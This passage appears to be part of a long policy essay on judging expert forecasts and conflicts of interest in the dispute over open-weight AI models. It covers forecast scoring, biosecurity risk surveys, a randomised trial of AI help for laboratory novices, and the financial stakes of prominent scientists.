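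Mayland gave only 2 per cent for 2027 because the question counts a problem as solved only when the Clay Institute says so, and the institute's rules require publication, general acceptance by mathematicians and a wait of at least two years. Under those rules the answer for 2027 will be "no", and the median expert's 10 per cent will earn an excellent Brier score of 0.01. If what OpenAI's agents did in September counted as a solution, the same forecast would score 0.81. Before praising a forecaster's record, an official should read how the organisers settled the questions, because a good score may reflect close reading of the rules rather than insight into AI.

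Between April and May 2026 the panel again rated AI's likely impact by 2040 on the statistician Nate Silver's ten-point scale, on which credit cards rank 7 and electricity 8. The experts' average rose from 7.86 to 8.06 and the superforecasters' from 7.50 to 7.89, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026). The superforecasters' earlier forecasts had lagged further behind events, so it was appropriate that they revised more. Among experts who expected artificial general intelligence this century, the median forecast was still 2050. The definition was demanding: AI had to outperform nine in ten professionals at nearly all desk work in every such occupation, at a reasonable cost.

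### Weighting experts by test questions

The panel's median counts every member equally. In *Experts in Uncertainty* (1991), Roger Cooke, a mathematician then at Delft University of Technology, proposed instead weighting experts by how well they answer test questions. These come from the same field as the real questions, and the organisers will learn the answers to them. For every quantity, the expert gives a low value that the truth has a 5 per cent chance of falling below, a median, and a high value that the truth has a 5 per cent chance of exceeding. If the expert is well calibrated, the true answers fall into the four resulting ranges about 5, 45, 45 and 5 per cent of the time.

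Cooke's calibration score is

C = P(χ² > 2N × Σ sᵢ ln(sᵢ ÷ pᵢ)).

N is the number of test questions, pᵢ is the expected share of answers in range i, sᵢ is the observed share, and χ² is a random quantity with a chi-squared distribution with three degrees of freedom. C is roughly the probability that a perfectly calibrated expert would do at least this badly by chance.

Suppose two experts each answer ten test questions. The first has 1, 4, 5 and 0 true answers in the four ranges, which gives C = 0.68. The second is overconfident and has 2, 3, 3 and 2, so four of the ten true answers fell outside the stated limits, and C is 0.10. Cooke multiplies C by a second score for how narrow the expert's ranges are, because otherwise an expert could do well by giving very wide ranges. If the two experts are equally precise, the first gets 87 per cent of the weight. Experts whose C is below a chosen cut-off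 get no weight.

Cooke's method nearly always does well on the test questions used to set its weights, which proves little. A harder test is whether the weights improve forecasts on other questions. In *Comment on Cooke's Classical Method* (2008), Robert Clemen held back one test question at a time and found that Cooke's weights beat equal weights in 9 of 14 studies, which luck alone would do about one time in five. Abigail Colson and Cooke reported a stronger result in 2017. They used 80 per cent of the test questions to set the weights and the rest to check them, and the weights beat equal weights in 26 of 33 studies, which luck would do about once in a thousand times. The weighted forecasts were about twice as informative as the plain average but somewhat less well calibrated, so an official who mainly fears nasty surprises might still prefer the average.

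Governments could apply Cooke's method, which weights experts by how well they answer test questions, to the dispute over open weights if they had suitable questions. Questions about benchmark scores would favour people who understand AI models. To identify people who understand misuse, organisers would have to ask about things like next quarter's ransomware payments or how quickly companies will fix a published software flaw. Hinton and LeCun would also have to agree to take the test.

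### Telling skill from luck

A few correct predictions are almost no evidence of skill. If 32 scientists answered five yes-or-no questions by tossing coins, on average one of them would get all five right, and journalists would probably seek out that scientist for interviews.

The number of forecasts needed depends on how different the forecasters are. Suppose that events of a certain kind happen with probability p. One forecaster knows this and says p, while another says q. To have an 80 per cent chance of detecting the difference between their Brier scores, at the usual 5 per cent significance level, an official needs roughly

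n ≈ 31 × p(1 − p) ÷ (p − q)²

independent questions. If p is 70 per cent and the weaker forecaster always says 50, that comes to about 160 questions. If the weaker forecaster says 60, it is about 650. Hinton, LeCun and Amodei have one or two scorable predictions each.

The questions also have to be independent, and questions about AI rarely are. The four results in the 2022 tournament amount to little more than one test, because they all depended on the same surge in language models and anyone who missed the surge missed all four.

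Large differences in forecasting skill show up sooner than small ones. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Ben Wilson, 2026) describes a contest on Metaculus between ten professional forecasters and the ten best AI forecasting programs. The professionals led by about 18 points a question in the first quarter of 2025 and about 20 in the second, and both leads were statistically significant. In summer 2026 they led by 0.26 points. If the two teams were equally good, a gap at least that large would appear 93 per cent of the time, so a whole season of questions was not enough to show which team was better.

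### From capability to the effects of openness

Even a long record of accurately predicting benchmark scores might not qualify someone to judge whether models should be released openly. *AIA Forecaster*, a 2025 technical report on an AI forecasting system, concludes from earlier research that skill in one domain need not carry over to another, and adds that specialists are often poor forecasters even in their own field. In his prediction about radiologists, for example, Hinton understood better than almost anyone how quickly image recognition was improving but misjudged what hospitals would do with it. Todd found the reverse among forecasters in 2025, when most underestimated AI's capabilities but rightly expected little effect on employment and economic growth so far.

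The expert panel has forecast the gap between open and closed models. In September 2025 the best open models averaged 17.2 per cent on a set of difficult tests, and the best closed models averaged 30 per cent. The median expert expected closed models to reach 50 per cent and open models 37 per cent by the end of 2027, rising to 70 and 53 per cent by the end of 2030. Murphy and colleagues report that some panellists thought closed developers would keep their lead because they can spend far more on computing power, while others expected open developers to copy closed developers' techniques. But officials can't work out from a gap in percentage points how many months defenders have to prepare, and the gap shrinks automatically once both kinds of model approach full marks.

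Forecasts about harm come closer to what officials need. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026), the median expert gives a 62 per cent chance that by 2050 AI will cause an event that kills at least 50 people or does $100 billion of damage, and the median superforecaster gives 70 per cent. The panel also forecast that Americans will report $46 billion of cybercrime losses to the FBI in 2031 if AI improves slowly, and $70 billion if it improves rapidly. It did not make separate forecasts for whether or not developers publish their models' weights.

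The organisers could ask for the second pair of forecasts in the same way, with one forecast of losses in 2031 if the leading Chinese and American developers keep publishing weights and one if they stop. In *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, Scott Alexander (2026) says that AI forecasting programs now match the best people on ordinary questions, but he lists conditional questions like these among the abilities that researchers still need to test. Conditional forecasts by people are also hard to score, because only one of the two worlds will come about. Organisers can score a forecaster's figure for that world, but they can't score the difference in losses between the two, which is what an official has to weigh.

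## Expert forecasts of biological risk with open and closed models

In July 2025 the Forecasting Research Institute published forecasts of the chance of a human-caused epidemic under different conditions, one of which included closed model weights. Most of the forecasters were specialists in biology or biosecurity, so they knew more about biological harm than Hinton or LeCun does.

### What the specialists forecast

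The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards* surveyed 46 specialists and 22 generalists with strong forecasting records. Of the specialists, 78 per cent had doctorates, and 27 said they had expertise in both biosecurity and laboratory research. Participants estimated the chance that people would cause an epidemic in 2028 that kills more than 100,000, then estimated it again under 13 assumptions about what AI could do.

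The median specialist put the risk of an epidemic that kills at least 100,000 people at 0.3 per cent for the year. The median rose to 1.5 per cent when specialists assumed that AI would match the best of five teams of virologists on the Virology Capabilities Test, a set of questions about solving problems in experiments. The generalists' answers were similar. The increase amounts to at least 1,200 expected deaths a year.

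The institute also asked how much rules could reduce the risk if AI had enabled half of non-experts to make influenza virus. The specialists' median estimate of the risk in that case was 1.25 per cent. It fell to 0.4 per cent if two sets of rules were in force. One required the most advanced models to have closed weights and safeguards against jailbreaks, which are prompts that get around a model's safety training. The other required companies that sell custom DNA to screen their customers and orders.

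### Why the survey cannot isolate closed weights

An official deciding about open models would want to know how much of the fall from 1.25 to 0.4 per cent came from closing the weights. The survey doesn't show this, because participants considered closed weights only together with jailbreak safeguards. Two experts could agree with both medians and still disagree completely about how much openness adds to the risk, as in this table, whose middle row is invented.

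| Rules in force | Expert A | Expert B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1.25% | 1.25% |
| Screening and jailbreak safeguards, weights open | 0.45% | 1.10% |
| Screening and jailbreak safeguards, weights closed | 0.40% | 0.40% |

Expert A's forecasts imply that closing the weights would reduce the risk by 0.05 percentage points, which may not justify the harm to research and competition. Expert B's forecasts imply a reduction of 0.70 points, which is most of the total risk.

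The institute had a sensible reason for combining closed weights with safeguards. Safeguards protect little once the weights are public, and a closed model without safeguards still answers dangerous questions. Screening happens at the companies that sell DNA, so it applies whichever model the customer used. A defender of openness could therefore accept every number in the survey and propose screening alone. Officials could find out whether the specialists agree by asking them to fill in the middle row.

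People who quote the 0.4 per cent figure may not realise that it involves closed weights. The abstract of the full study, *Forecasting LLM-Enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards*, and the institute's list of key findings mention only safeguards and screening.

### A threshold that AI had already passed

Most participants expected AI to match the top virologists only after 2030. The institute then worked with SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation, and found that OpenAI's o3 had already done so by April 2025.

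A specialist who puts the overall risk at 0.3 per cent, and at 1.5 per cent if AI passes the test, can't have given AI more than a 20 per cent chance of passing, because 20 per cent of 1.5 is already 0.3. Once AI has passed, a consistent specialist would raise the estimate to 1.5 per cent, five times the original figure.

The institute surveyed a second group of forecasters after o3's result and found no sign of such a rise. Their median for 2028 was again 0.3 per cent, even though their question also counted outbreaks that did $1 trillion of damage, which should have raised the figure. They were different people, and some may not have known about o3. It is also possible that experts overreact to a hypothetical success, or stop trusting a test as a sign of danger once AI has passed it.

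Policymakers could reasonably distrust such tests. Turner (2026), in *AI Biosecurity Benchmarks and Real-World Risk*, discusses how far their scores fall short of estimating actual danger. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026) reports that, among 57 novices working on biology problems at a computer, those with AI were about four times as accurate as those without. Whether that help carries over to a laboratory is a separate question that researchers can test.

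### The Active Site trial

Active Site, a non-profit that studies AI in biology, ran that test in the summer of 2025. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) describes the randomised controlled trial. The team recruited 153 people with little or no laboratory experience, mostly undergraduates, for 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks. Participants were assigned at random to two groups. One could use only the internet, and the other could also use the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI. The team announced in advance that its main measure would be how many people completed all three core tasks, which together stand in for the work of making a virus. The staff who judged the results didn't know which group each person was in.

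The models ran without the companies' safety filters, so participants had roughly what a person would get by removing the safeguards from an equally capable open model. But every model in the trial was closed, and the trial compared using AI with using only the internet.

Four of the 77 participants with AI completed the core tasks (5.2 per cent), as did five of the 76 without it (6.6 per cent). With so few successes, one or two lucky results could have reversed the order. Hong and colleagues calculated that if AI had doubled the odds of success, their trial would have had only a 36 per cent chance of detecting it. An official who thought "no effect" and "doubled odds" equally likely before the trial should therefore now put the probability of "no effect" at only about 60 per cent.

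Other results leaned in AI's favor. People with AI did better on four of the five tasks and got further on 21 of the 22 intermediate steps that the team tracked. Pooling all the tasks, the team estimated that AI made success on a typical task 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62. They chose this analysis after seeing how few people had finished, so it carries less weight than the measure they had announced beforehand. Both groups named YouTube as their most helpful resource, and people with AI found the AI less helpful by the end than in the second week.

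### What forecasters had expected

Before the results were known, the institute asked 77 people to predict them: 30 superforecasters, 30 biosecurity experts and 17 virologists. Parry, Williams and colleagues, in *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, compare their median forecasts with the outcome:

| | Internet only | Internet and AI |
|---|---|---|
| Virologists | 30% | 40% |
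| Superforecasters | 8% | 16% |
| All 77 forecasters | 12% | 27% |
| Actual result | 6.6% | 5.2% |

The trial was too small to rule out a modest effect, but it did refute the median forecast. If 27 per cent of novices with AI could complete the tasks, as forecast, the chance of seeing four or fewer successes among 77 would be about one in a million.

Virologists, who know the work best, made the least accurate forecasts. They greatly overestimated how well novices would do with or without AI, perhaps because they had forgotten how hard a routine procedure is for a beginner. Parry and colleagues warn that the differences between the groups are noisy, and none was statistically significant. The ranking also changes if an official wants to know the marginal risk, which depends on the ratio of success with AI to success without it. The virologists' medians imply that AI multiplies success by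 1.3, compared with 2 for the superforecasters, so the virologists were closer to the trial's pooled estimate of 1.4.

### How far the results moved them

Three months after the first survey, 65 of the 77 experts answered again, having seen the results and one another's forecasts. Twenty-six lowered their estimate of the chance of a large outbreak in 2028, nine raised it and 30 did not change it. The group's median fell from 0.3 to 0.2 per cent. The estimate from the 15 people who had predicted the trial best also fell, from 0.18 to 0.10 per cent.

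Their views also converged. In the first survey, the middle half of the forecasts ran from 0.005 to 1 per cent, a 200-fold range, and in the second the spread was much narrower. Some of this agreement may be conformity, since people tend to lower their forecasts when they see that everyone else has given a lower number. Parry and colleagues showed participants the trial's results and the other forecasts together, so they can't separate the two effects.

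The participants also said how future results would change their forecasts. If a repeat with newer models found that 25 per cent of people with AI succeeded, compared with 5 per cent of those without, the median forecast of a large outbreak would rise from 0.3 to 0.7 per cent. This gives officials a rough way to relate a measurable result to the risk they care about, with a fivefold advantage in the laboratory roughly doubling the forecast risk.

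The forecasters didn't expect such a result soon. Their median forecast was that 7 per cent of people with AI would succeed in a 2026 repeat of the trial and 11 per cent in 2030. These figures may be too low, as many forecasts of AI progress have been. *Why didn’t LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* (Rodriguez, Mak and Admans, 2026) reports that researchers from SecureBio and RAND reread participants' conversations with the models and found that the mid-2025 models often gave wrong advice, including mistakes that 2026 models no longer make. A new trial could therefore find a larger benefit.

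### Objections to the forecasts

The panels were small and were not random samples. The institute recruited some specialists from workshops on AI and biosecurity, which probably attract people who already worry about the subject. The generalists, chosen for their forecasting records, gave similar answers, which is somewhat reassuring.

Nobody can check these probabilities soon enough to help policymakers. A yearly risk of 1.5 per cent means about one epidemic in 67 years, and 0.3 per cent means one in 333, so if 2028 passes without one, we will have little evidence about which forecast was more accurate. An earlier forecast of a similar kind is also hard to score. In a 2005 survey for the American senator Richard Lugar, experts put the chance of a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear attack within five years at 50 per cent. Whether one occurred depends on whether the chlorine bombs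 that insurgents used in Iraq in 2007 count.

One response is to examine the risk in stages. Righetti (2025), in *Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism*, did this for epidemics started by lone attackers, from how many people would try to how many attempts would spread. He estimated that the yearly risk of such an epidemic would rise from 0.15 to 1.0 per cent if AI enabled another 10 per cent of science graduates to make a virus as complex as influenza and also helped them plan an attack. His range for the higher figure was 0.15 to 13 per cent. Eleven reviewers, a mix of experts and superforecasters, gave median estimates of 0.1 and 0.6 per cent for the same two figures.

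Those sixfold rises resemble the fivefold rise in the institute's survey, but the agreement is weaker evidence than it looks because the institute helped run Righetti's survey. Righetti also co-authored the Active Site trial. Few people study this question, and they know one another, so officials should not count each of their reports as independent evidence.

A more basic objection is that forecasters had little evidence to work from. *The Reality of AI and Biorisk* (Peppin, Reuel and colleagues, 2024) found that research on the danger was often speculative and used immature methods. Studies that compared language models with the internet had found no statistically significant advantage for the models. Information is also only an early step towards an attack, which requires materials, equipment and skill as well, and no study had linked AI's help with information to success in the later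 steps. The paper called for experiments with clear controls and an analysis of the whole chain of steps. Some of its authors work for Cohere and Mistral, and Mistral publishes open models. Another, Stephen Casper, also led the study of open-weight risks that Bengio co-wrote, so the paper doesn't represent only one side.

The Active Site trial is close to what Peppin and colleagues asked for, and its main result supports their scepticism about the models of the time. But it tested only part of the chain, and working in a fully equipped laboratory with the materials supplied made the task easier than it would be in real life. Other features, such as the eight-week limit and the ban on studying at home, made it harder. Jia, Bostock and Mak (2026) argue in *The Myth of the “Tacit Knowledge” Barrier* that the simplest kinds of misuse need only basic skills, so governments shouldn't count on inexperience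 to stop people.

### Finding where experts disagree

Even imperfect conditional forecasts can show what a dispute is about. In mid-2026 the Forecasting Research Institute asked its monthly panel how likely an AI-related catastrophe that kills more than 10 per cent of humanity is by 2050. The median expert put the chance at 1 per cent if AI progresses slowly until 2030 and at 5 per cent if it progresses rapidly. Two people could accept both figures and still have overall risk estimates that differ nearly fivefold, because they expect different rates of progress.

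The same method would help with open weights. Hinton and LeCun could each estimate the risk of an attack if governments require DNA screening but allow open models, and again if governments require screening and ban open models. If their estimates differed only in the first case, they would know they disagree about how well screening works, which researchers could test.

A test of this kind can change minds. After one trial, 35 of 65 forecasters changed their estimates, though the median change was small. Hinton, Bengio and LeCun have argued in open letters and posts since 2023, and none has changed sides. Revising an estimate volunteered in a survey is easier than retreating from a famous public position, but the forecasters had also said beforehand what they expected, so they could see that they were wrong.

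### Testing before an irreversible release

Trials are slow compared with the release of new models. In an essay on the website of METR (2026), a group that tests AI models, Righetti says that the Active Site trial cost $1.9 million and took a team of four more than a year. Companies often release a model only days or weeks after finishing it, and four new leading models appeared while the trial was running. He proposes running a large trial about every six months and relying on quicker tests in between.

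He adds that this works only where a company can reverse its decision. For an open model, the trial would have to come first.

The best open models trail the best closed ones by months, so researchers could test a new closed model to learn roughly what open ones will be able to do later. But they would have little time to warn officials before a comparable open model appeared. Participants in Active Site's study finished in August 2025 and the results came out the following February, a delay about as long as the longer estimates of the gap. Researchers would have to start testing as soon as the closed model came out and publish much faster.

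## Employers, shares and funding

Until researchers can test models faster, officials will depend on advice, and most of the famous scientists in the dispute over open models have a stake in its outcome. LeCun's new company has raised a billion dollars. Dario Amodei runs Anthropic, which sells closed models and went public in November 2026. A conflict of interest is a stake that could sway someone's judgement, whether or not it does. Officials can't observe a scientist's motives, but they can compare what the scientist said before and after the stake changed.

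### LeCun before and after Meta

LeCun founded the AI research laboratory at Meta, then called Facebook, in 2013 and left the company at the end of 2025, according to Cyprus Mail's *Former Meta AI chief raises 1 billion to move beyond LLMs* (2026). He defended openness while Meta was publishing its Llama models, and Meta had a commercial reason to agree with him. The Decoder's *Meta-AI chief Yann LeCun fears bleak AI future*, written when Llama 2 was current, suggests that Meta wanted Llama to become a standard like Google's Android so it could earn money from services around it. An official at that time couldn't tell whether LeCun would have said the same if Meta hadn't employed him.

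LeCun has kept arguing for openness since he left Meta. His new company, AMI, promises on its website to work with academics through "open publications and open source". *LeCun blasts Fable and Mythos bans* (Kitson, 2026) reports that in June 2026 he also condemned the American government for blocking foreigners from two of Anthropic's closed models, and compared the block to banning the printing press. He had little to gain commercially from defending access to Anthropic's products, though AMI, which is based in Paris, would be among those shut out.

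Meta's salary alone can't explain LeCun's view on openness. But his new employer has a similar interest, since a start-up with far less computing power than the largest companies benefits when others share their work. LeCun hasn't moved to a company that loses money when models are open, which would be a stronger test of whether his view depends on his employer's interests.

LeCun's technical claims now also affect the value of his own company, AMI. It raised $1.03 billion in March at a valuation of $3.5 billion, from investors including the chipmaker Nvidia (Bloomberg Government, *Yann LeCun’s New AI Startup Raises $1 Billion in Seed Funding*, 2026). AMI is building "world models", which learn from video and other data about the physical world. *A toddler beats ChatGPT* (Dina, 2026) reports that LeCun calls large language models a dead end. That claim supports his case for openness, and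 it is also AMI's pitch to investors. But he was already making it in 2022, when he worked for a company that was building language models. His remarks from that period deserve more weight than the ones he makes now.

The Decoder argues that LeCun was eminent enough to choose his employer, so his statements probably reflected his own beliefs. LeCun has said he accepted Facebook's offer in 2013 on condition that the laboratory did its research openly. That makes it less likely that Meta bought his opinion, but if scientists and companies choose each other partly for their views, officials may hear an unrepresentative sample. Suppose 100 scientists are evenly split over openness, and companies that favour it hire 20 of its supporters and five of its critics and have them speak publicly. An official who hears only those 25 will find 80 per cent in favour, although none has changed their mind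 or said anything insincere.

### Hinton after Google

Hinton worked for Google from 2013, when it bought his start-up, until May 2023. He wrote on Twitter that he had left so he could talk about AI's dangers without considering the effect on Google. He also told the BBC that he wanted to say some good things about the company, and that they would be more credible if he no longer worked there.

Geoffrey Hinton began criticising open models within weeks of leaving Google. Google sells access to closed models, so listeners could easily have dismissed the same remarks from an employee as company policy. He no longer had a salary to protect, though officials could reasonably ask whether a former employee still owns shares. By his own account he had changed his mind about AI's dangers only that spring, so there is no long period of silence at Google to compare with what he said afterwards.

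Hinton's reason for leaving suggests that scientists who stay may also feel they should consider their employer before speaking, even if nobody has told them what to say. An official who asks five company scientists for their opinions may hear only what they feel free to share.

### The stakes of Bengio, Ng, Li and Amodei

| Scientist | Main known stake | What the scientist has said about openness |
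|---|---|---|
| Bengio | LawZero, the non-profit he founded in June 2025 with about $30 million from donors | Likened open release of powerful AI to handing out weapons in 2023, and still warns against it |
| Ng | AI Fund, which starts companies that build on AI models, and a seat on Amazon's board since 2024 | Warned in 2023 that fear of extinction could lead to laws against open source, and says much the same now |
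| Li | World Labs, which the chipmaker AMD agreed to buy in September 2026 | Called the choice between open and closed a false one in August 2026 |
| Amodei | Anthropic, which he co-founded and runs | Warned the US Senate about uncontrolled releases in 2023, and opposed a ban on Chinese open models in 2026 |

LawZero tries to design AI that is safe by construction, and its income depends on donors who think AI is dangerous. Its first donors included the Future of Life Institute, Open Philanthropy, Schmidt Sciences and Jaan Tallinn, a founding engineer of Skype. Bengio had stated his view of open models two years before he founded LawZero, so the donations can't have caused it. Tallinn and Eric Schmidt, who funds Schmidt Sciences, also invested in Anthropic in 2021, and would gain from rules that favour closed models if they still own shares. But Bengio's October 2026 letter urged researchers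 who care about safety to leave the leading AI companies, which is not in the interest of their investors.

Ng has interests on both sides of the openness debate. Cheap open models help the start-ups he funds. Amazon, where he is a board member, publishes open models, but it has invested billions of dollars in Anthropic and sells access to Anthropic's closed models. He took his position on openness before he joined the board.

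Li's stake has changed most recently. AMD will pay $8.2 billion for World Labs, entirely in its own shares, and Li will become AMD's chief scientist, according to Oreskovic (2026), in *AMD acquires startup cofounded by 'godmother of AI' Fei-Fei Li*. AMD is trying to win customers from Nvidia, and it gains when companies can download a model and run it on whatever chips they like. In announcing the deal, World Labs (2026) committed to "widely accessible open models". Officials can't treat Li's August remarks as predating this interest, because World Labs had worked with AMD since 2025 and AMD's chief executive was an early investor.

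Amodei has the most direct stake. Anthropic raised $81 billion from its share sale, and Faisal points out that every company that adopts an open model is one less customer for Anthropic. Amodei has run a seller of closed models since 2021, so officials can't compare what he said about them with and without that interest, but they can compare his statements as the stake grew. In July 2023, according to Guancha (观察者网), he told senators that releasing models beyond their developers' control could lead to a very dangerous place. Three years later, with far more money involved, he called open models without dangerous capabilities "a public good". These statements don't show that money was hardening his public position.

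### What markets reveal about the money

Share prices are one possible way to estimate how much companies stand to gain or lose from openness. Björkegren studied how financial markets moved around 47 model releases, 23 open and 24 closed, between late 2022 and 2025. He compared prices from 15 trading days before each release to 15 days after, adjusting for overlapping releases and the general trend.

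Björkegren's clearest result is that the yield on 30-year US Treasury bonds, the annual return investors get for lending to the government, fell by 0.13 to 0.18 percentage points around closed releases and rose by 0.11 to 0.15 points around open ones. The difference is larger than the quarter point by which the Federal Reserve usually changes its own interest rate. He found no similar pattern when he sorted the models by quality or the open ones by country.

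He offers several possible explanations. Open models may lead many ordinary firms to borrow and invest, or investors may expect faster growth or greater danger when open models improve. The release dates could also have coincided with other news. None of these explanations shows how much Anthropic or Meta would gain from a change in the law.

Share prices bear more directly on that question but are too noisy to settle it. In 2023 and 2024 the shares of Nvidia, Meta, Microsoft, Google and Amazon did worse around open releases than around closed ones. When Björkegren added the releases from 2025, Google and Amazon shares did slightly better around open releases, and many of the results were not statistically significant. The prices customers pay are more informative. Björkegren cites two studies in which open models cost 70 to 90 per cent less than closed models of similar ability, so sellers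 of closed models would benefit from a rule that removed open ones.

### How much interests distort advice

Medicine has the best evidence on how money affects expert conclusions. *Industry Sponsorship and Research Outcome* (Lundh, Lexchin and colleagues, 2017) reviewed 75 papers on the subject for Cochrane, an organisation that combines the results of medical studies. Manufacturer-funded studies of drugs and medical devices reached favourable results 1.27 times as often as other studies, and favourable conclusions 1.34 times as often. If 60 per cent of other studies reached favourable conclusions, about 80 per cent of manufacturer-funded ones would.

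The sponsored studies did no worse on the usual checks of scientific method, so looking for sloppy work wouldn't have revealed the problem. Sponsors can influence results in other ways, for example by testing a new drug against a weak rival. Some of the difference may also be innocent, since companies prefer to pay for trials of products they expect to succeed.

The effect can be much larger. In 1998 Deborah Barnes and Lisa Bero examined 106 review articles on whether passive smoking harms health. Of the 31 whose authors had ties to the tobacco industry, 29 (94 per cent) concluded that it doesn't, compared with 10 of the other 75 (13 per cent).

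Many institutions respond by asking experts to disclose their interests. Daylian Cain, George Loewenstein and Don Moore tested disclosure in *The Dirt on Coming Clean* (2005). Students guessed the value of jars of coins that they could see only briefly and from a distance, with help from advisers who could examine the jars closely. Advisers who earned more when the guesses were accurate suggested about $16.50 on average. Advisers who earned more when the guesses were high suggested about $20 if the students didn't know about this incentive, and about $24 if they did.

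After a disclosure, the guessers discounted the advice more, but by less than $3, which didn't offset the extra $4 that the advisers had added. Cain and colleagues suggested that advisers exaggerate to offset the discount they expect, and that they feel freer to mislead someone who has been warned. Scientists who give evidence in public have reputations to protect, so the effect on them may be smaller. *Nothing to Declare* (2014), a later paper by Sunita Sah and Loewenstein, found that advisers who could choose to avoid a conflict of interest were more likely to do so if they would otherwise have to disclose it. A disclosure rule might therefore persuade a professor to turn down a consulting contract, but it can't do the same for a company's founder.

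Professors have ties to industry too. In *The Grey Hoodie Project* (2021), Mohamed Abdalla and Moustafa Abdalla studied computer scientists at four leading North American universities. Among those whose funding they could trace, more than half had received money directly from large technology companies, and more than four in five had received such money or worked for one of the companies. An official who consulted only experts without any ties would have few to choose from.

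Abdalla and Abdalla counted academics' funding ties to technology companies but didn't measure whether those ties changed anyone's opinion. The direction of any effect on views about openness is also hard to guess, because the companies disagree about openness. In 2023, a grant from Meta would have pulled a professor toward openness and one from OpenAI away from it.

### A worked example of discounting

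Officials can use likelihood ratios to decide how much to discount an interested opinion, as they can with an opinion that one expert copied from another. Suppose an official thinks it equally likely that publishing a certain model would be dangerous and that it would not. Three people then say that it would. The percentages in this table are invented:

| Who says "dangerous" | Chance of saying so if true | Chance of saying so if false | Likelihood ratio | Official's new probability |
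|---|---|---|---|---|
| A neutral specialist | 67% | 33% | 2 | 67% |
| A seller of closed models | 95% | 90% | 1.06 | 51% |
| A seller of open models | 30% | 3% | 10 | 91% |

The seller of closed models would have warned that the model was dangerous almost regardless of the facts, so the official learns almost nothing from the warning. The seller of open models rarely gives such a warning, and hardly ever when it is false, so an official who discounted all interested people's statements equally would lose some of the best evidence available. If the official starts with a 50 per cent estimate that the model is dangerous, and the seller of closed models has a 10 per cent chance of calling it safe when it is safe and 5 per cent when it isn't, hearing that seller call it safe should lower the estimate to 33 per cent.

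The weight of a warning depends largely on how often the speaker would give it if it were false. If the seller of closed models did so 50 per cent of the time instead of 90, the ratio would be 1.9, nearly as high as the neutral specialist's. Officials could estimate this roughly by listing the last ten open models that a company or scientist commented on and counting how many it or they called safe. If the verdict was the same on all ten, the same verdict on an eleventh would provide little evidence.

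The articles on passive smoking show how low the ratio can be. Passive smoking harms health, yet 94 per cent of the authors with industry ties said it didn't. Even if all of them would have said so had it been harmless, their ratio would be only about 1.07. Among the other authors, 13 per cent said it was harmless, so their ratio could be as high as about 7.5.

Several statements in the dispute over open models went against the speaker's interest. Z.ai's staff stressed that release is irreversible, although their company publishes its models' weights. While Meta was spending heavily on language models, LeCun predicted that their progress would level off. But OpenAI's judgement that its open model added little risk was in OpenAI's interest, so an official should rely on the tests behind it rather than on the company's word.

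Some statements only appear to go against the speaker's interests. In September 2026 Amodei again called for slower AI development, while Nvidia's chief executive urged developers to "run as fast as you can", according to Slashdot's *Anthropic Commits to Independent AI Evaluators, Wants Slower Development* (2026). A slowdown would delay Anthropic's products, but it could protect the company's lead over competitors. Nvidia's chief executive gave up nothing by urging speed, since his company sells chips to nearly every developer in the race.

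### LeCun's charge against Amodei

On 22 November 2026, three days after Anthropic's shares began trading, LeCun posted a reply to someone who had shared a video of Amodei's 2023 testimony. He accused Amodei of hyping danger so that governments would outlaw open models, and wrote that Amodei's aim was to "stay in control". He also compared Amodei to the Ottoman rulers who banned printing in Arabic, and claimed that Amodei had left OpenAI because he wasn't going to control it. Faisal reported on 25 November that Amodei had not responded.

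Amodei had answered a similar accusation four months earlier, when officials in Washington were reportedly considering a ban on American companies using Chinese open models. In a statement on Anthropic's website, he acknowledged that a ban would protect American AI companies from competition, but wrote that this "has never been my goal". He said Anthropic had never advocated a ban on open models and that this one would not reduce misuse, because legitimate American businesses are unlikely to be the ones misusing models. He asked instead for tighter limits on selling advanced chips to China, a crackdown on industrial-scale distillation (training a model on the outputs of a better one), and mandatory safety tests for every sufficiently capable model, open or closed.

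An official can treat this statement as evidence about LeCun's charge. If Amodei wanted to make open models illegal, he would probably have welcomed the proposed ban or kept quiet, though he might have opposed it for appearances. Suppose he had a 30 per cent chance of opposing it publicly if the charge is true, and an 80 per cent chance if it is false. The likelihood ratio is 0.30 ÷ 0.80, or 0.375, so an official who thought the charge 50 per cent likely to be true should now think it 27 per cent likely.

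Amodei's critics have a good reply. Masnick (2026), who writes for the technology site Techdirt, argued that Anthropic "just wants to ban everything that makes them good", and pointed out that it has never released an open model. The limits on chips and distillation that Amodei supports would weaken the Chinese companies that publish the best open models. The mandatory tests he supports would apply to Anthropic too, but could be harder for open models to pass, since Amodei himself says it is very difficult to put guardrails on them. These measures would therefore probably help Anthropic against its open competitors. This accusation is narrower than LeCun's and fits the published record better, but it doesn't show whether Amodei supports the measures because they help Anthropic or because he fears the risks he describes.

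LeCun has also given two explanations for Amodei's warnings. In October he told Forlini (2026), in *AI 'godfather' Yann LeCun has 'zero concerns' about human extinction*, that Amodei was "completely deluded". In November he described someone who exaggerates to keep control. Both can be true of one person, because people easily believe what suits them, but officials should respond differently to each. If someone is deluded, his warnings are sincere and may rest on reasons others can check, but officials can learn nothing from a schemer's warnings. LeCun offered little evidence for either explanation, and he too leads a company that would benefit if officials ignored Amodei.

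### Do motives matter?

Pointing to someone's motives doesn't refute their argument. Hinton's point that fine-tuning costs far less than training would be just as sound if Google had paid him to make it, and Amodei's point that a ban on business use would not stop criminals doesn't depend on who owns Anthropic's shares. Anyone who can assess an argument should judge it on its merits, whatever the speaker's financial interests. Otherwise each side can dismiss the other's arguments without answering them, as LeCun did when he called the warnings hype.

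Motives matter when the listener can't assess the argument. An official who accepts a claim about biology or network security because an expert made it is relying on the expert's honesty and judgement, and a stake in the answer can affect both. Goldman, whose 2001 paper listed interests among the evidence novices can use, noted that if two people contradict each other and only one has a reason to lie, that person loses more credibility. In the dispute over open models, nearly everyone has such a reason. Discounting Amodei and LeCun equally would leave an official about as unsure whom to believe as before, but with more reason to look for tests that outsiders have repeated.

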